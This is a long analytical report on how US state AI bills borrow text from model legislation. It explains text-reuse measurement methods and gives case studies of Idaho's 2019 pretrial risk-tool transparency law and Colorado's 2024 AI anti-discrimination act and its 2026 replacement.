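Missouri's governor vetoed a bill because it cited the wrong federal statute, an error that legislators had copied from an ALEC model, according to Jansa and his co-authors. Jansa told Route Fifty (2022) that in later work on vaping, bullying and organ donation, he found that more copying was associated with about a 12% reduction in a policy's success. He added that a state still gets most of the benefit from having the policy.

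Frontier-safety bills may be copied less closely than simpler bills. Hansen and Jansa (2021), in *Complexity, Resources and Text Borrowing in State Legislatures*, studied 18 policies and found that legislatures rewrite complex policies more than simple ones. Legislatures with few resources rewrote the complex policies about as often as those with more resources. If frontier bills follow this pattern, later versions should differ noticeably from the first, even in states with small legislative staffs. Rewriting gives opponents more chances to weaken a provision, but it also lets supporters fix mistakes.

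LaCombe, Audero and Spicka (2025), in *Model Legislation and the Diffusion of LGBTQ Policies*, traced the text of bans on gender-affirming care and bans on conversion therapy. They found that states borrowed more from other states with similar party control, ideology and legislative resources. Interest groups were more central to the spread of the gender-affirming care bans.

### How much legislation comes from models

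The largest journalistic attempt to count copied bills was *Copy, Paste, Legislate*, a 2019 investigation by USA TODAY, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity. Reporters collected more than 2,100 model bills and used software to compare them with nearly a million bills, most of them introduced between 2010 and October 2018. The software compared a model with a bill only if they shared a keyword, such as "guns". It then looked for strings of at least six words that appeared in both, and scored each pair out of 100 based on the length of the longest string and the number of shorter ones.

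The reporters counted a bill as copied only if it scored at least 80, and found copied bills in every state. They estimated that another 10,000 bills with lower scores were probably copies. The method also misses bills that reword a borrowed idea and bills copied from a model that a group keeps private.

In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin estimated that legislators derived 10,370 introduced bills and 1,573 enacted ones from business groups' model bills between 1995 and 2013, or about 0.8% of all bills introduced and 0.7% of those enacted. One of the reporters later suggested on Twitter that nobody had been able to measure special-interest authorship concretely before. Farrell (2019) disputed this in *The Lavatories of Democracy*, a review of Hertel-Fernandez's book on the subject.

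These shares are small, but a few hundred copied laws could matter a great deal if they concern important subjects. The two percentages are also close, which suggests that model bills from business passed at about the same rate as other bills. A model bill therefore seems to help more with getting a proposal introduced in many states than with getting it passed. Copied bills could start to crowd out others as soon as they are introduced, because each extra bill competes for hearings even if it never passes.

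### Measuring shared text

*Text reuse* is wording shared between bills, which researchers measure by computer as evidence of copying. The main methods are easiest to compare on a small example. Here are three invented clauses:

- **Clause A:** A deployer shall notify each consumer before using an automated decision system.
- **Clause B:** A landlord shall notify each tenant in writing before using an automated decision system.
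- **Clause C:** Landlords must warn applicants if software will help to judge them.

The simplest method cuts each clause into overlapping word sequences. With sequences of three words, clause A begins "a deployer shall", "deployer shall notify", "shall notify each", and so on. The *Jaccard index* divides the number of sequences that two texts share by the number of different sequences they contain between them:

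J(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

Clause A has ten sequences and clause B has twelve. They share five: "shall notify each" and the four in "before using an automated decision system". Together they contain 10 + 12 − 5 = 17 different sequences, so the index is 5/17, or about 0.29. That is low for two clauses that are so obviously similar, because each changed word alters up to three sequences.

*Cosine similarity*, which Jansa and his co-authors used, compares how often each word appears and ignores the order. Clauses A and B are 12 and 14 words long and have ten words in common, and neither repeats a word, so their similarity is 10/√(12 × 14), or about 0.77. Small edits lower the score only slightly, but "the landlord shall sue the tenant" and "the tenant shall sue the landlord" would score a perfect 1.

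*Local alignment* takes word order into account and tolerates edits. Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, applied it to about 500,000 state bills using the Smith-Waterman algorithm, developed in 1981 to match genetic sequences. The algorithm lines up two texts, adds points for matching words, subtracts points for mismatches and gaps, and finds the stretch with the highest total. Suppose each match adds 2 points and each mismatched pair or skipped word subtracts 1. Clauses A and B have ten matches (20 points), two mismatches ("deployer" with "landlord" and "consumer" with "tenant") and two skipped words ("in writing"), so their score is 20 − 2 − 2 = 16.

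Clause C shares no words with clause A, so all three methods score the pair zero. *Sentence embeddings* can help. A language model turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings usually get similar lists, and researchers compare the lists. An embedding model would probably rate A and C as fairly close. But it would do the same for two clauses that people wrote independently on the same subject, so a high score is weak evidence of copying. Changing "shall notify" to "need not notify" might also barely change the score, although it reverses the law.

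Boilerplate causes the opposite problem. Suppose that a chatbot bill and a fishing-licence bill both end with this sentence: "If any provision of this act is held invalid, the remaining provisions shall remain in effect." The bills are unrelated, but their shared sentence scores higher than the related clauses on every word-based measure.

| Method | Clauses A and B | Clauses A and C | Identical boilerplate |
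|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index, three-word sequences | 0.29 | 0 | 1 |
| Cosine similarity, word counts | 0.77 | 0 | 1 |
| Local alignment score | 16 | 0 | 32 |

Linder and his co-authors cite a New Jersey bill about insurers and optometrists that opens with "Be It Enacted by the Senate and General Assembly of the State of New", words that could match a bill on any subject in another state. To correct for this, they reduce the score of passages that resemble many other matched passages. They compare each passage with 1,000 random ones, take the average cosine similarity, and multiply the score by one minus that average. If the boilerplate above had an average similarity of 0.7, its score would fall from 32 to 9.6. If the notice clauses had an average of 0.2, their score would fall only from 16 to 12.8, correctly ranking them above the boilerplate.

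The team then checked whether high scores identify related bills. They took 1,000 bills from tables in which the National Conference of State Legislatures groups bills by topic, and tried to predict which pairs came from the same table. On a measure where a perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.06, local alignment scored 0.17 and cosine similarity 0.15. Pairs with high alignment scores usually came from the same table, but most pairs from the same table had low scores. Text reuse is therefore good evidence that two bills are connected, but finding none is only weak evidence that they aren't.

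### What researchers have found for AI bills

The most detailed comparison of AI bills with model bills is *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, published in January 2026 by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues compared 1,804 state and federal bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025 with three model bills. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law wrote the first, a broad civil-rights bill for the digital age. The human-resources software company Workday reportedly wrote the second, and ALEC wrote the third.

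They called a bill "highly similar" to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences had a close match in the bill. To count, a sentence had to contain at least ten words and score at least 80% on a similarity measure based on how many insertions and deletions turn one sentence into the other. Twelve bills met this standard for the Lawyers' Committee model, nine for Workday's and four for ALEC's. That is at most 25 of the 1,804 bills, or about 1.4%, and fewer if any bill matched more than one model.

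The civil-rights text appeared in Congress and in four states, including Illinois and New York. Workday's text appeared only in states, and the number of bills matching it fell from five in 2024 to one in early 2025. Pham and his co-authors think press coverage and opposition from advocates may have contributed to the drop. The 2025 count covers less than four months, but those months include the busiest part of the year for many legislatures.

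These counts need careful interpretation. The news outlet The Record had earlier linked a Connecticut bill, SB 2, to Workday's model, but the bill fell below the ten-sentence standard. Four of the bills that match the Lawyers' Committee model date from 2023, although the committee released its model only in December of that year. Some of the shared text may be older than the model, or legislators may have added it to their bills later. Researchers need dated drafts to determine who copied whom, because a similarity score can't show this.

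The study compared bills with only three models, so it doesn't show how much states copy from each other. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a conference paper from April 2026, examines more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025. It reports that copying between states is rare and mostly limited to definitions, while repetition within a state is common. This repetition often occurs because legislators refile failed bills or introduce the same bill in both chambers, so a count of AI bills overstates the number of separate proposals competing for a legislature's time.

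Earlier work studied which states adopted AI legislation rather than how the bills were worded. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) identified 181 AI bills between 2018 and 2022, of which states enacted 27. A state was not significantly more likely to adopt AI legislation after a neighbouring or ideologically similar state had done so. States were less likely to adopt it when unemployment or inflation was high, perhaps because legislators worried about how AI bills would look to anxious voters.

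This is weak evidence against diffusion. With so few enacted laws, the estimate for neighbours is very imprecise. In the main model, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly a third of the normal odds to about fifteen times them. The study also treats all AI laws as one policy, so a state that created a study committee could count as following a neighbour that restricted sentencing algorithms. The data end in August 2022, shortly before ChatGPT made AI much more prominent.

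None of this research tests relabelling directly. Researchers could test it by comparing the text of AI bills with earlier bills from the same groups. If an AI bill reused a remedy from a 2012 bill with the word "algorithm" added, for example, the older agenda would be easy to see.

### When a definition matters more than the rest

Even if states mostly copy definitions from each other, the copying matters because definitions determine whom a law covers. Two 3,000-word bills that shared only a 60-word definition of "automated decision system" would have a Jaccard index of only about 0.01, again using three-word sequences. Both laws would still apply to the same software, and a company that successfully lobbied for a narrow definition in the first state would also benefit in the second.

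Small edits to a definition can matter just as much. A bill might cover "software that makes hiring decisions". If an amendment adds "without human review", an employer can escape the law by having a manager approve each result. The two versions would still score as almost identical on any of the word-based measures.

Copying definitions is also risky when they refer to each other. *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (2026) gives the example of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which defines "consumer report" and "consumer reporting agency" partly in terms of each other. This loop has contributed to long arguments about which companies the law covers. Pham and colleagues found a similar loop among three definitions in the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, a bill in Congress based on the Lawyers' Committee model, so a state that copied those definitions would also copy the ambiguity.

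The origin of a definition is especially important for frontier safety because definitions from anti-discrimination bills usually describe systems that make decisions about individual people, such as applicants or tenants. A general-purpose model that helps someone design a pathogen makes no such decision, so a frontier duty attached to that definition might never apply to it. California's SB 53 avoids this problem by using a computation threshold, and later frontier bills have drawn on a shared template. However, a state that copied the threshold without California's annual review could be left with an outdated one.

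Two laws can share a definition and have opposite effects. One state could use California's definition of a frontier model to require outside audits of those models, and another could use it to exempt them from regulation. Researchers who want to know whether frontier-safety rules are spreading therefore need to compare the duties the laws impose separately from the definitions.

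## Idaho 2019: the bail industry and algorithmic transparency

Idaho's House Bill 118, which became law in March 2019, is the earliest of the seven cases. It covers the scoring tools that help judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial. A trade group for bail insurers, which stood to lose business to those tools, helped draft the bill.

### Why bail insurers worried about a questionnaire

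Bail is a financial guarantee that a defendant will return to court. If a judge sets it at $10,000, a defendant who doesn't have the money can pay a bail agent a premium, usually 10%, or $1,000. The agent keeps the premium whatever happens. If the defendant never returns, the company backing the bond owes the court the full $10,000, as ALEC (2009) explained in a paper defending the industry.

The American Bail Coalition represents the insurance companies that underwrite bail bonds. According to The Marshall Project's *When Freedom Isn't Free* (2015), the coalition's director told a few dozen state legislators at a closed session of an ALEC conference that reformers were threatening the industry. Gordon (2021) argues in *Corporate Manipulation of Commercial Bail Regulation* that the industry's economic and lobbying power is extremely concentrated.

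The bail industry's main competitors are publicly funded pretrial services agencies, which recommend releasing some defendants without a bail agent's bond. Each such release can cost a bail agent a premium. Risk-assessment tools make these releases easier to justify by estimating how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit a new crime.

Ada County, which includes Boise, uses a simple risk-assessment tool. According to KTVB's *Predicting risk*, staff from the sheriff's office interview most people soon after arrest and fill in an eight-question form. One question is whether the person has missed court two or more times. Each answer is worth a set number of points, and the total, between 0 and 14, places the defendant in one of six risk categories. The judge sees the result before setting bail but does not have to follow it.

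By 2019 some states were trying to replace cash bail with risk-scoring tools. California passed a law to do so in August 2018. The next day, a committee organised by the American Bail Coalition filed a referendum that suspended the law, and voters repealed it in 2020, according to the Brennan Center. A 2018 campaign in Idaho involved the state Supreme Court. Greg Chaney, the Republican member of the Idaho House who sponsored HB 118, writes in *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency* (2019) that the campaign aimed to remove the right to bail from the state constitution and use risk scores to help decide whom to detain.

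Some evidence supported the industry's position. ALEC cited a 2004 study by two economists, which found that defendants released on a commercial bond were 28% less likely to miss court than similar defendants released on their own promise to return. Chaney cited research from Kentucky, where a risk tool barely reduced the jail population and missed court dates rose. Neither finding rebuts the main argument against cash bail, which is that it keeps people in jail because they are poor.

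### From a bias test to a disclosure duty

The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019), as Chaney introduced it in February, banned any pretrial risk algorithm until tests showed it was "free of bias". To pass the tests, an algorithm had to "predict successfully at the same rate" for legally protected groups as for everyone else, and its errors had to be balanced between those groups and everyone else. The bill also opened the algorithm's documents and data to the public.

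That definition might have been impossible to satisfy, depending on how a court read it. Suppose 50 of 100 defendants in one group would miss court if released, and 20 of 100 in another. A tool flags 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second as high-risk. In both groups, 80% of the flags are correct, and the tool catches 80% of the people who would miss court. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 reliable defendants in the first group (20%) and only 4 of the 80 in the second (5%). A useful tool that sometimes flags reliable people cannot equalise all three percentages unless both groups miss court at the same rate.

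Chaney and his Democratic co-sponsor, Senator Cherie Buckner-Webb, first presented the bill as a measure against racial bias. KTVB's *Bipartisan bill seeks to prevent racial bias in criminal risk-assessment* linked the bill to a 2016 ProPublica investigation, which found that COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white defendants.

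At a House committee hearing on February 19, which Jacobson and colleagues reconstruct from recordings, Representative Hartgen denied that the tools were biased in this way. Mark Manweiler, speaking for Idaho's criminal defence lawyers, said that cash bail was already unfair to poor defendants, while bias in the algorithms was "a theoretical potential problem". He objected that the bill was a solution in search of a problem and would block bail reform. Cohen, March and Olsen had described much the same pattern, in which solutions go looking for problems, in 1972.

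The supporters then shifted their emphasis to transparency. Jeff Clayton, the American Bail Coalition's executive director, told the committee that it was "the heart and most important piece of this bill". If legislators could agree on nothing else, he said, they should at least open the tools to inspection. Chaney made the same argument in closing. The ACLU of Idaho had testified about racial bias and described a lawsuit over an algorithm that had cut disabled people's Medicaid benefits. Jacobson and colleagues believe the Medicaid example helped win over sceptics, because it turned a dispute about criminal justice into one about how the government uses technology.

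The bill left the committee by a narrow margin. On February 27 the House adopted Chaney's own amendment, the Idaho Legislature's *House Amendment to H.B. No. 118* (2019), which removed the bias test and kept the transparency duties. According to the Idaho Legislature's record of the bill, the House passed this version 66 to 2 on March 4, with Hartgen in favour. The Senate made smaller changes and passed it 33 to 0. The House approved the final version 60 to 0 on March 25, with ten members absent, and the governor signed it three days later.

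The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118, As Amended, As Amended in the Senate* (2019), the version that became law, requires the documents and data behind a risk tool to be open to public inspection and testing. It also lets defendants review the calculations behind their own scores, and it bars a tool's builders and users from claiming trade secrecy to keep these materials out of a court case.

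Chaney has given two explanations for dropping the bias test. In his 2019 article, he wrote that users had practically admitted the tools could not pass it, and that he did not want to eliminate the tools. But in MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools*, he said he would rather lose the tools than use biased ones. Either way, the test was dropped because legislators saw it as a ban on the tools.

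### Who wrote the bill, and who wanted it

Jacobson and colleagues describe Clayton as central to drafting and amending the bill. Chaney writes that he drafted it himself, drawing on a legal scholar's work and on principles from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil-rights groups. His article does not mention the American Bail Coalition. Both accounts could be true, since sponsors often work from other people's suggestions. The ACLU of Idaho also proposed wording for the amended bill, according to its *2019 Legislative Report* (2019).

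The bill's supporters had very different reasons for backing it. Haunschild (2019) gave it a positive score for government transparency in *House Bill 118*, a rating for the conservative Idaho Freedom Foundation. Chaney had expected developers to fight the bill, but John Arnold, whose organisation funded a widely used risk tool, also endorsed the transparency requirements. He did so even though he expected them to discourage private companies from building such tools.

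Civil-rights groups and the bail industry agreed about the flaws of risk-assessment tools but not about what should replace them. After the Leadership Conference and other groups criticised the tools in 2018, the American Bail Coalition issued a statement about the groups' position. Smith replied for the Leadership Conference's sister organisation, in *Here's Our Stance on Pretrial Justice System Reform*, that the industry had completely misinterpreted that position. The groups also wanted to abolish money bail.

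This is close to Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists, with the insurers as the bootleggers. The final wording gave the insurers less than they might have hoped for, because it replaced a bias test that could have removed the tools from Idaho's courts with a disclosure duty that left them in place. Ada County's staff completed about 5,700 assessments between February and late 2019, and began using a revised form in November.

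Clayton seems to have valued the stronger version. In JURIST's *The Black Box of Bail Algorithms* (2019), published about two weeks after the House removed the bias test, he still praised the bill for requiring algorithms to be free of bias before use. But he had also told the committee to pass the transparency clause if it passed nothing else. That clause could help his members by giving critics of a risk tool material to attack it with.

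### Evidence from legislators and four other laws

Jacobson and colleagues wanted to know why early AI bills often won support from both parties. In December 2021 they emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators and received answers from 129 legislative offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. Nobody from California or Texas responded. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

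The parties agreed on general statements but disagreed on what form regulation should take. Almost everyone (96%) thought AI needed careful management, which is hard to oppose, and 65% preferred to start regulating immediately. But 67% of Democrats wanted formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred lighter oversight. The gap was similar on police use of AI, where 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

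The survey's findings of disagreement between the parties are more reliable than its findings of agreement, because with only about 43 Democrats in the sample, it could easily miss a real difference of 15 percentage points. People who answer an unsolicited survey about AI may also be unusually interested in the subject.

For their case studies, Jacobson and colleagues started from 19 AI measures that states enacted between 2019 and 2022. Most of these encouraged AI or set up bodies to study it. The researchers chose four cases that imposed rules, one of which, on hiring in Illinois, covers two laws.

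| Law | Problem that supporters stressed | Remedy | Who had to comply | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho 2019, risk tools | Racial bias, then transparency | Bias test, then disclosure | Public agencies and tool builders | Narrow in committee, unanimous at the end |
| Illinois 2019, hiring | Privacy and transparency | Notice and consent before AI reviews a video interview | Employers | Bipartisan |
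| Illinois 2021, hiring | Racial bias | Report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state | Employers who let AI alone choose whom to interview in person | A small group of Republicans opposed |
| Colorado 2021, insurance | Racial discrimination | Companies test their own systems and report on them | Insurers | Party-line |
| Colorado 2022, facial recognition | Several risks, including racial bias | Pause on new purchases, with interim rules | Police and public schools | Bipartisan |

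Illinois is the clearest comparison because the same legislature acted on the same subject twice. In 2019, Davidsmeyer, a Republican representative, supported the hiring bill because it only required employers to tell applicants about the AI. The 2021 reporting duty came with no enforcement, and another Republican, Wheeler, described it as "dipping our toe in the water". Some of his colleagues still considered it an unacceptable burden on small businesses.

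Strict remedies do not always divide the parties. Colorado's 2022 pause on facial recognition was stricter than anything in the Illinois laws, yet it won votes from Republicans who had strongly opposed the insurance bill a year earlier. Jacobson and colleagues point to differences in who testified. Six academics supported the pause, and the only two opponents who testified represented the security industry and Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company. Colorado's police chiefs also wanted to stop buying the technology until the state had rules. On the 2021 insurance bill, ten insurance associations were opposed or asked for major changes, twelve civil-rights, consumer and economic-justice groups were in support, and no academics testified.

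Another explanation is that the facial-recognition and Idaho laws mainly restricted government agencies, while the insurance law restricted private companies. Conservatives who distrust regulation may also distrust secret government software, as the Idaho Freedom Foundation's rating suggests. Four cases are too few to separate these explanations. Even within Idaho, the amendment changed both the stated problem and the remedy, so the votes cannot show which change mattered more. Manweiler objected because he feared that the bias test would block bail reform, which suggests that the remedy mattered.

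The study also covers only bills that became law, so it would omit an AI bill defeated in another state by arguments about racial bias. It therefore shows how some sponsors avoided or survived a partisan fight, but not how often such fights stop a bill.

### Was HB 118 a relabelled agenda?

The American Bail Coalition's goal predates the bill. The industry had opposed pretrial release programmes for decades and had already used disclosure rules against them. In 2008 ALEC approved a model bill called the Citizens' Right to Know: Pretrial Release Act. The model bill required pretrial agencies to publish their budgets and report how many of the people they helped release had missed court or faced new charges. A judge could order an agency to cut its budget by 25% for repeated violations. ALEC reported that Texas and Florida had adopted the model bill.

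ALEC Exposed's *Citizens' Right to Know*, a critical commentary, calls the model bill part of the bail industry's effort to suppress its competitors and notes that bail companies did not face similar reporting requirements. The Professional Bail Agents of the United States (2017) later praised a federal bill with the same name. HB 118 requires disclosure of how a tool works rather than how an agency performs, but it also makes the industry's competitors open their records.

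The remedy would also make sense without AI. The law covers any pretrial process that "creates or scores particular factors" to estimate risk, which would include Ada County's eight questions on a sheet of paper. Chaney's amendment replaced the word "algorithm" with "tool", and the enacted text never mentions artificial intelligence. Proprietary software makes the ban on trade-secret claims more important, but a company could also keep a paper scoring system secret.

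The bail industry backed HB 118, but so did the ACLU, which wanted to protect defendants, and a funder of risk tools. Relabelling therefore accurately describes what the American Bail Coalition was doing, but it doesn't explain all the support for the bill. A defendant who discovers an error in a risk score benefits from the law regardless of why the bail insurers wanted it.

### How a demanding duty becomes a disclosure duty

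No frontier-safety bill existed in 2019, so HB 118 could not have displaced, weakened or advanced one. The case is useful because the legislature replaced a required result with a duty to publish information, and the reasons are on record.

The bias test required proof before a tool could be used. Because the tools' users could not promise that proof, opponents could treat the test as a ban, and people who wanted bail reform had a reason to resist it. A frontier-safety bill would face the same difficulty if it required developers to prove that a model could not contribute to a catastrophe, because there is no accepted test that could prove this. A duty to publish a safety framework is easier to pass into law because developers can comply without settling how safe is safe enough.

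California's SB 53 also relies on disclosure, but it may not have come from the same kind of bargaining. In Idaho, the sponsor replaced the test after a specific objection. Showing that something similar happened with SB 53 would require evidence from its drafts and negotiations.

Disclosure is also likely to achieve more in Idaho's courts than in frontier safety. A defendant has a strong reason to check a risk score and a lawyer who can challenge it before a judge. Researchers can compare the scores with what defendants later did. With frontier risks, nobody is in the defendant's position until a catastrophe happens, and publishing everything about a dangerous model could help people misuse it. California therefore allows redactions, which leave outsiders with less to check.

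Supporters of a disclosure law may hope to strengthen it later, and Illinois did add a reporting duty to its hiring law within two years. But Representative Flowers, a Democrat, had warned that notice alone could give employers cover to use AI without addressing discrimination. The survey gives some reason to think a stronger duty could attract both parties. In it, 45% of respondents supported making companies assess the risks of certain AI products, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. However, the question did not mention outside audits or penalties, and the Illinois reporting duty lost Republican votes even though it included neither.

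## Colorado 2024: anti-discrimination law applied to AI

In May 2024, Colorado enacted Senate Bill 24-205, which made companies that build or use AI for important decisions responsible for guarding against discrimination. It was much more demanding than Idaho's 2019 disclosure law, which legislators had passed after dropping a bias test. Legislators in Connecticut, Virginia and Texas proposed laws similar to Colorado's, but none of those states enacted one. Colorado repealed its own law in 2026, before any company had to comply.

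### Discrimination without intent

US civil-rights law has long covered unintentional as well as deliberate discrimination. A practice has a *disparate impact* if it looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group, such as people of one race or sex, regardless of intent. The Supreme Court recognised this in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company's diploma requirement and aptitude tests for its better jobs kept out Black workers at a much higher rate than white workers, and the company had not shown that they measured ability to do the work. Congress wrote the principle into employment law in 1991.

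As a rule of thumb, federal agencies suspect disparate impact in hiring when one group's pass rate on a test is below 80% of another's. If 60 of 100 white applicants pass and 42 of 100 Black applicants do, the Black pass rate is 70% of the white rate, which falls below the threshold. The employer can defend the test by showing that the job requires it, but the applicant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to use.

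Such a claim is hard to bring when software makes the selection. A rejected applicant may not know that a program ranked the applications and is unlikely to have seen the pass rates. The company that designed the program is usually not the employer, so a law about employers may not cover it. SB 24-205 addressed both problems by giving companies duties that applied before anyone complained.

### What SB 24-205 required

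The final text of Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defines "algorithmic discrimination" as any condition in which the use of an AI system results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of a protected characteristic. Including "impact" brings in the older doctrine of disparate impact. But other laws determine which impacts are "unlawful", so the act seems mostly to have added duties to prevent discrimination that was already illegal.

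The law classed an AI system as "high-risk" if it made a "consequential decision" or was a substantial factor in making one. A consequential decision was one with a significant effect on a person's access to education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on the cost or terms of any of these. A system was a substantial factor if its output helped to make the decision and could change the outcome. The classification therefore depended on how a company used a system, regardless of how capable the system was.

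The act distinguished *developers*, which build or substantially modify AI systems, from *deployers*, which use high-risk ones. Both had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. If a company met the act's more specific duties, a court would presume it had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise.

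Suppose a property company with 200 employees buys software that scores rental applicants. The developer would have to tell the company what kind of data the software was trained on, its known limitations, and how the developer had tested it for discrimination. The property company would have to run a risk-management programme, assess the software's impact every year, and tell applicants about the software before making a decision. A rejected applicant could learn the main reasons, correct wrong data, and appeal, to a human reviewer if technically feasible. If either company found that the software had discriminated, it would have 90 days to tell the attorney general.

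The act had many exceptions. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from the programme and the assessment if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data. Insurers subject to Colorado's 2021 insurance law counted as compliant. Only the attorney general could enforce the act. A company had a defence if it found and fixed its own violation while following a recognised risk-management standard.

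### The working group and the software company

The bill's immediate source was a network of state legislators. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, described his plans for a multistate working group in May 2023, and its first cohort had more than 60 members, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. Future of Privacy Forum (2024) counted over 200 members from more than 45 states by October 2024. The forum, a Washington think tank, ran the meetings until February 2025, while the legislators set the agenda. Its report on state AI laws mentions one event featuring Maroney, Robert Rodriguez of Colorado, Michelle Maldonado of Virginia and Giovanni Capriglione of Texas, all of whom sponsored bills discussed here.

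The group wanted to spare companies a patchwork of state laws. Maroney and Rodriguez worked on identical bills that other states or Congress could use, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. In the open letter *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, Kawasaki, Hughes and colleagues promised draft model bills for 2025 but added that a model from some of the group's members did not imply endorsement by the others.

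Some of the wording came from industry. The Record reported that key language in Maroney's Connecticut bill matched Workday's model bill "nearly verbatim". Maroney said Workday's executives had sent him their model and he had considered its ideas. Workday told The Colorado Sun (2024) that it had engaged with legislators in Connecticut but not in Colorado, but Rodriguez said Connecticut's bill had influenced his. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, called the Colorado bill as good as he could hope for, given its origins in "model legislation written by an HR tech company". He disliked its weak enforcement and exemptions for small businesses and trade secrets.

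Maroney rejected the accusation that he and Capriglione were promoting industry-written bills. He told Fortune (2024) that the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, was buying advertisements against his bill. Both sides were partly right, because the industry was divided. A company that already sells hiring software to large employers may prefer one predictable rule, especially if it bars private lawsuits. Workday, for example, opposed allowing such lawsuits. Companies without such customers would mainly face a new cost.

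SB 24-205 partly meets the three tests for relabelling. Its goal was decades old, and much of its remedy would work without AI, since an employer could assess the impact of a written aptitude test in the same way. But the coalition behind it was new. The text that passed came through a legislators' network and a software company, while civil-rights groups had their own model bill from the Lawyers' Committee.

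### What other states kept and dropped

Connecticut's bill, SB 2, passed the state Senate in 2024 but failed after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto. Rodriguez then went ahead with his bill alone rather than drop it. Maroney's 2025 version was much broader than Colorado's law, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The 2025 bill also passed the Senate but died without a House vote after another veto threat.

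| Bill | Kept from the shared framework | Dropped or changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut SB 2 (2024) | High-risk systems; duties on developers and deployers | Added rules on political deepfakes and intimate images | Passed the Senate only |
| Connecticut SB 2 (2025) | Risk programmes and annual impact assessments | Wider scope than Colorado's law | Passed the Senate only |
| Virginia HB 2094 (2025) | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | Narrower test for high-risk systems, and fewer requirements | Governor vetoed it |
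| Texas HB 1709, the first TRAIGA | Reasonable care and impact assessments for high-risk systems | Added outright bans on some uses, such as social scoring | Sponsor replaced it |
| Texas HB 149, the final TRAIGA | Enforcement by the attorney general alone | No high-risk category, duty of care or impact assessments for companies; discrimination must be intentional | Became law in June 2025 |

Virginia's HB 2094 covered systems "specifically intended to autonomously" make consequential decisions or be a substantial factor in them. A company could try to avoid that definition by showing that it intended its software only to advise staff. Governor Glenn Youngkin still vetoed the bill, arguing that it would burden small firms and that existing laws dealt with discrimination.

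Texas made the largest change. The first version of its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) followed Colorado's law closely. The final version, which the law firm Steptoe (2025) lists as signed on June 22, kept the name and sponsor but gave up the older policy goal that had shaped the first. It forbids companies from developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent. If the tenant-scoring software rejected far too many disabled applicants because nobody had tested it, its developer could have broken Colorado's law through carelessness but would probably not have broken the Texas law.

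Like the business groups that write model bills, the network was better at getting bills filed than at getting the same duties enacted.

### Colorado's retreat

SB 24-205 was introduced on April 10, 2024, and the House passed it 41 to 22 on May 8. In between, legislators delayed its start from July 2025 to February 2026 and removed district attorneys' power to enforce it, leaving only the attorney general (Colorado General Assembly, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024, and bill text). Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat and former technology entrepreneur, signed it "with reservations" on May 17. In a letter to legislators, he criticised its "complex compliance regime" and warned that a patchwork of state laws could hold back innovation. He wanted Colorado to amend the act before it took effect unless Congress overrode state laws with a national approach.

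Legislators failed to agree on amendments in their regular 2025 session. In a special session that August, they postponed the law's start to June 30, 2026. A rival bill from the special session, the Colorado General Assembly's *Technology-Neutral Anti-Discrimination Clarification Act of 2026* (2025), would have declared that discrimination is illegal whatever tool a company uses. That bill pursued the older anti-discrimination agenda with very little AI regulation.

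In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to block the 2024 act, and Attorney General Phil Weiser agreed not to enforce it while the state worked on a replacement. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), became law in May with support from both parties.

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Notice, explanations and record-keeping |
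| Systems covered | AI that helps make a consequential decision and could alter it | Technology that processes personal data and materially influences such a decision |
| Risk programme and impact assessment | Required | Not required |
| Human review after an unfavourable outcome | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Small deployers | Partly exempt | No general exemption |
| Time to fix a violation | No guaranteed period | Usually 60 days, until 2030 |

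The new law confirms that both developers and deployers can be liable under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination law, with courts dividing the fault between them. It also voids most contract terms that would make one pay for the other's discrimination. This returns disparate impact to anti-discrimination law, where people sue after a harm, and leaves the AI law to cover disclosure. Idaho's legislators had made a similar retreat within weeks, while Colorado's took two years.

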